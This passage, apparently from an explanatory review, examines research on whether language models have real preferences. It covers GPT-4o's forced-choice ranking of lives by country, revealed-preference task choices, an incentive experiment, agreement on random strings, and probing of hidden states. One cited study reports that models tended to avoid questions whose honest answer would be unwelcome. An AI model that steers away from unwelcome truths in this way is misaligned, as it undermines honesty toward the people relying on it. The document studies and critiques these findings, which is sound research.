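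They also used GPT-4o to repeat Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model's answers again ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, the model chose it for every pair.

Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives have equal value, and a forced choice could expose a leaning that this neutral answer hides. Neutral questions about a model's beliefs have a similar problem. But GPT-4o's leaning could also be so slight that it only breaks ties, and a fitted scale can make a consistent tie-break look like a firm ranking. The "exchange rate" of ten lives to one therefore describes GPT-4o's answers when it has to choose, and is poor evidence of how it would treat people when it doesn't have to choose.

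Mazeika and colleagues had also tested whether their results were stable, and found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels. These correlations are compatible with Khan and colleagues' results, because every version still forced the model to choose. A high correlation is also easier to get in a ranking that includes both disasters and gifts, where the order of most outcomes is obvious, than in a ranking of 11 countries.

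### Choices that lead to action

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the revealed preferences of 20 models by having them carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked one and then answered it. Each model made 900 choices between questions of ten types. The researchers put the options in random order and estimated each model's tendency to favor a position separately from its preferences.

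Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective writing they produce when they can write about anything, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, other things being equal, a model would choose a question with an unwelcome answer over one without only about 14% of the time. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. On a set of professional tasks, however, the link between capability and coherence was no longer significant after the researchers excluded models that strongly tended to choose an option because of its position.

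They argue that the choices have real consequences because the model has to do the work. This distinguishes the choices from survey answers, but the consequences act as an incentive only if the model cares which task it gets, which the experiment is partly meant to find out. They also note that a similar study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), found only moderate coherence.

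In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether a stated preference motivates a model. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know the outcomes compared the text written for a high-ranked outcome with the text written for a low-ranked one.

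| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising preferred outcomes did not reliably change the quality of the models' work. The models had room to improve, since a plain instruction to try hard produced better work. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since harmful ones made the work worse. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have been trained to work equally well for any acceptable cause. Either way, the utilities did not predict how well the models worked.

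*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a narrower gap in economic games. It used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the final round, when they had no later moves to plan for. The most consistent mismatch concerned the model's own monetary payoff.

### Agreement on meaningless strings

A model may repeat a choice even when nothing in the options makes it better than the others. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Different models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35 between pairs. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

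The measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for how often each model uses each letter, so a shared tendency to answer "A" can't explain the result. If two models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they agreed on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. The models must have responded similarly to particular strings. The researchers attribute this to inductive biases, tendencies built into the models that do not depend on knowledge. Some of the agreement could come from a tendency to pick a letter that had just appeared in the string. If the strings drew evenly on the 94 printable characters of a standard keyboard, about three quarters of them contained a capital A, B, C or D.

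Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they share a value. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that most models rank types of question similarly. Some of this similarity could arise because models react alike to the text of the options. The test with random strings does not explain why a model would keep choosing the same outcome when that outcome's letter changes, because the letters in the test stood for nothing. A closer control would offer two meaningless outcomes in both orders and check whether utilities fit those choices as well.

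### What counts as a preference

On one view, a stable and coherent pattern of choices that persists when the order changes is enough to count as a preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues use the word this way, to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. The best argument for this view is that people already judge each other's preferences by their choices, without inspecting anyone's brain or establishing what the other person feels. The pattern also matters whatever its cause. A model that reliably ranks some job applicants lower harms them even if it has nothing like a wish to do so.

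This standard is easy to meet, though. A program that always chose the longer description would give the same answer in both orders and, apart from ties, never produce a cycle. Few people would conclude that it wanted the events in the longer descriptions to happen. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the program does favour longer descriptions, and that rewording the outcomes would reveal this, so the solution is to vary the tests more rather than make the definition stricter.

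Others require a preference to guide action outside the questionnaire. Their best argument is that we attribute preferences to explain and predict what someone will do. If a ranking predicts only further answers of "A" or "B", it describes how the model answers questionnaires. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is the clearest example of a gap between stated preferences and action, although it tests only one kind of action. A person can sincerely prefer one policy to another and still not write a better essay when a sponsor promises to fund the preferred policy.

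A preference might also have to correspond to an internal state that produces the choice, which would rule out patterns that merely happen to fit a utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues predicted utilities from hidden states with probes, but that does not show that the model uses the information. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the hidden states of Gemma-3-27B that tracked its choices between tasks as the prompt changed. Pushing the hidden states along this direction changed what the model chose.

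The same direction also predicted and steered the model's choices when a prompt made it play an evil character, whose preferences were the opposite of the usual assistant's. The direction seems to represent what the current character prefers. This finding supports the claim that something inside the model drives the choices, but it does not show whether any of the preferences belong to the model rather than to a role.

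GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country is doubtful on all of these views. The ranking disappeared when the model could answer "no preference". Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested whether the model would follow the same order when, for example, dividing medical aid between countries.
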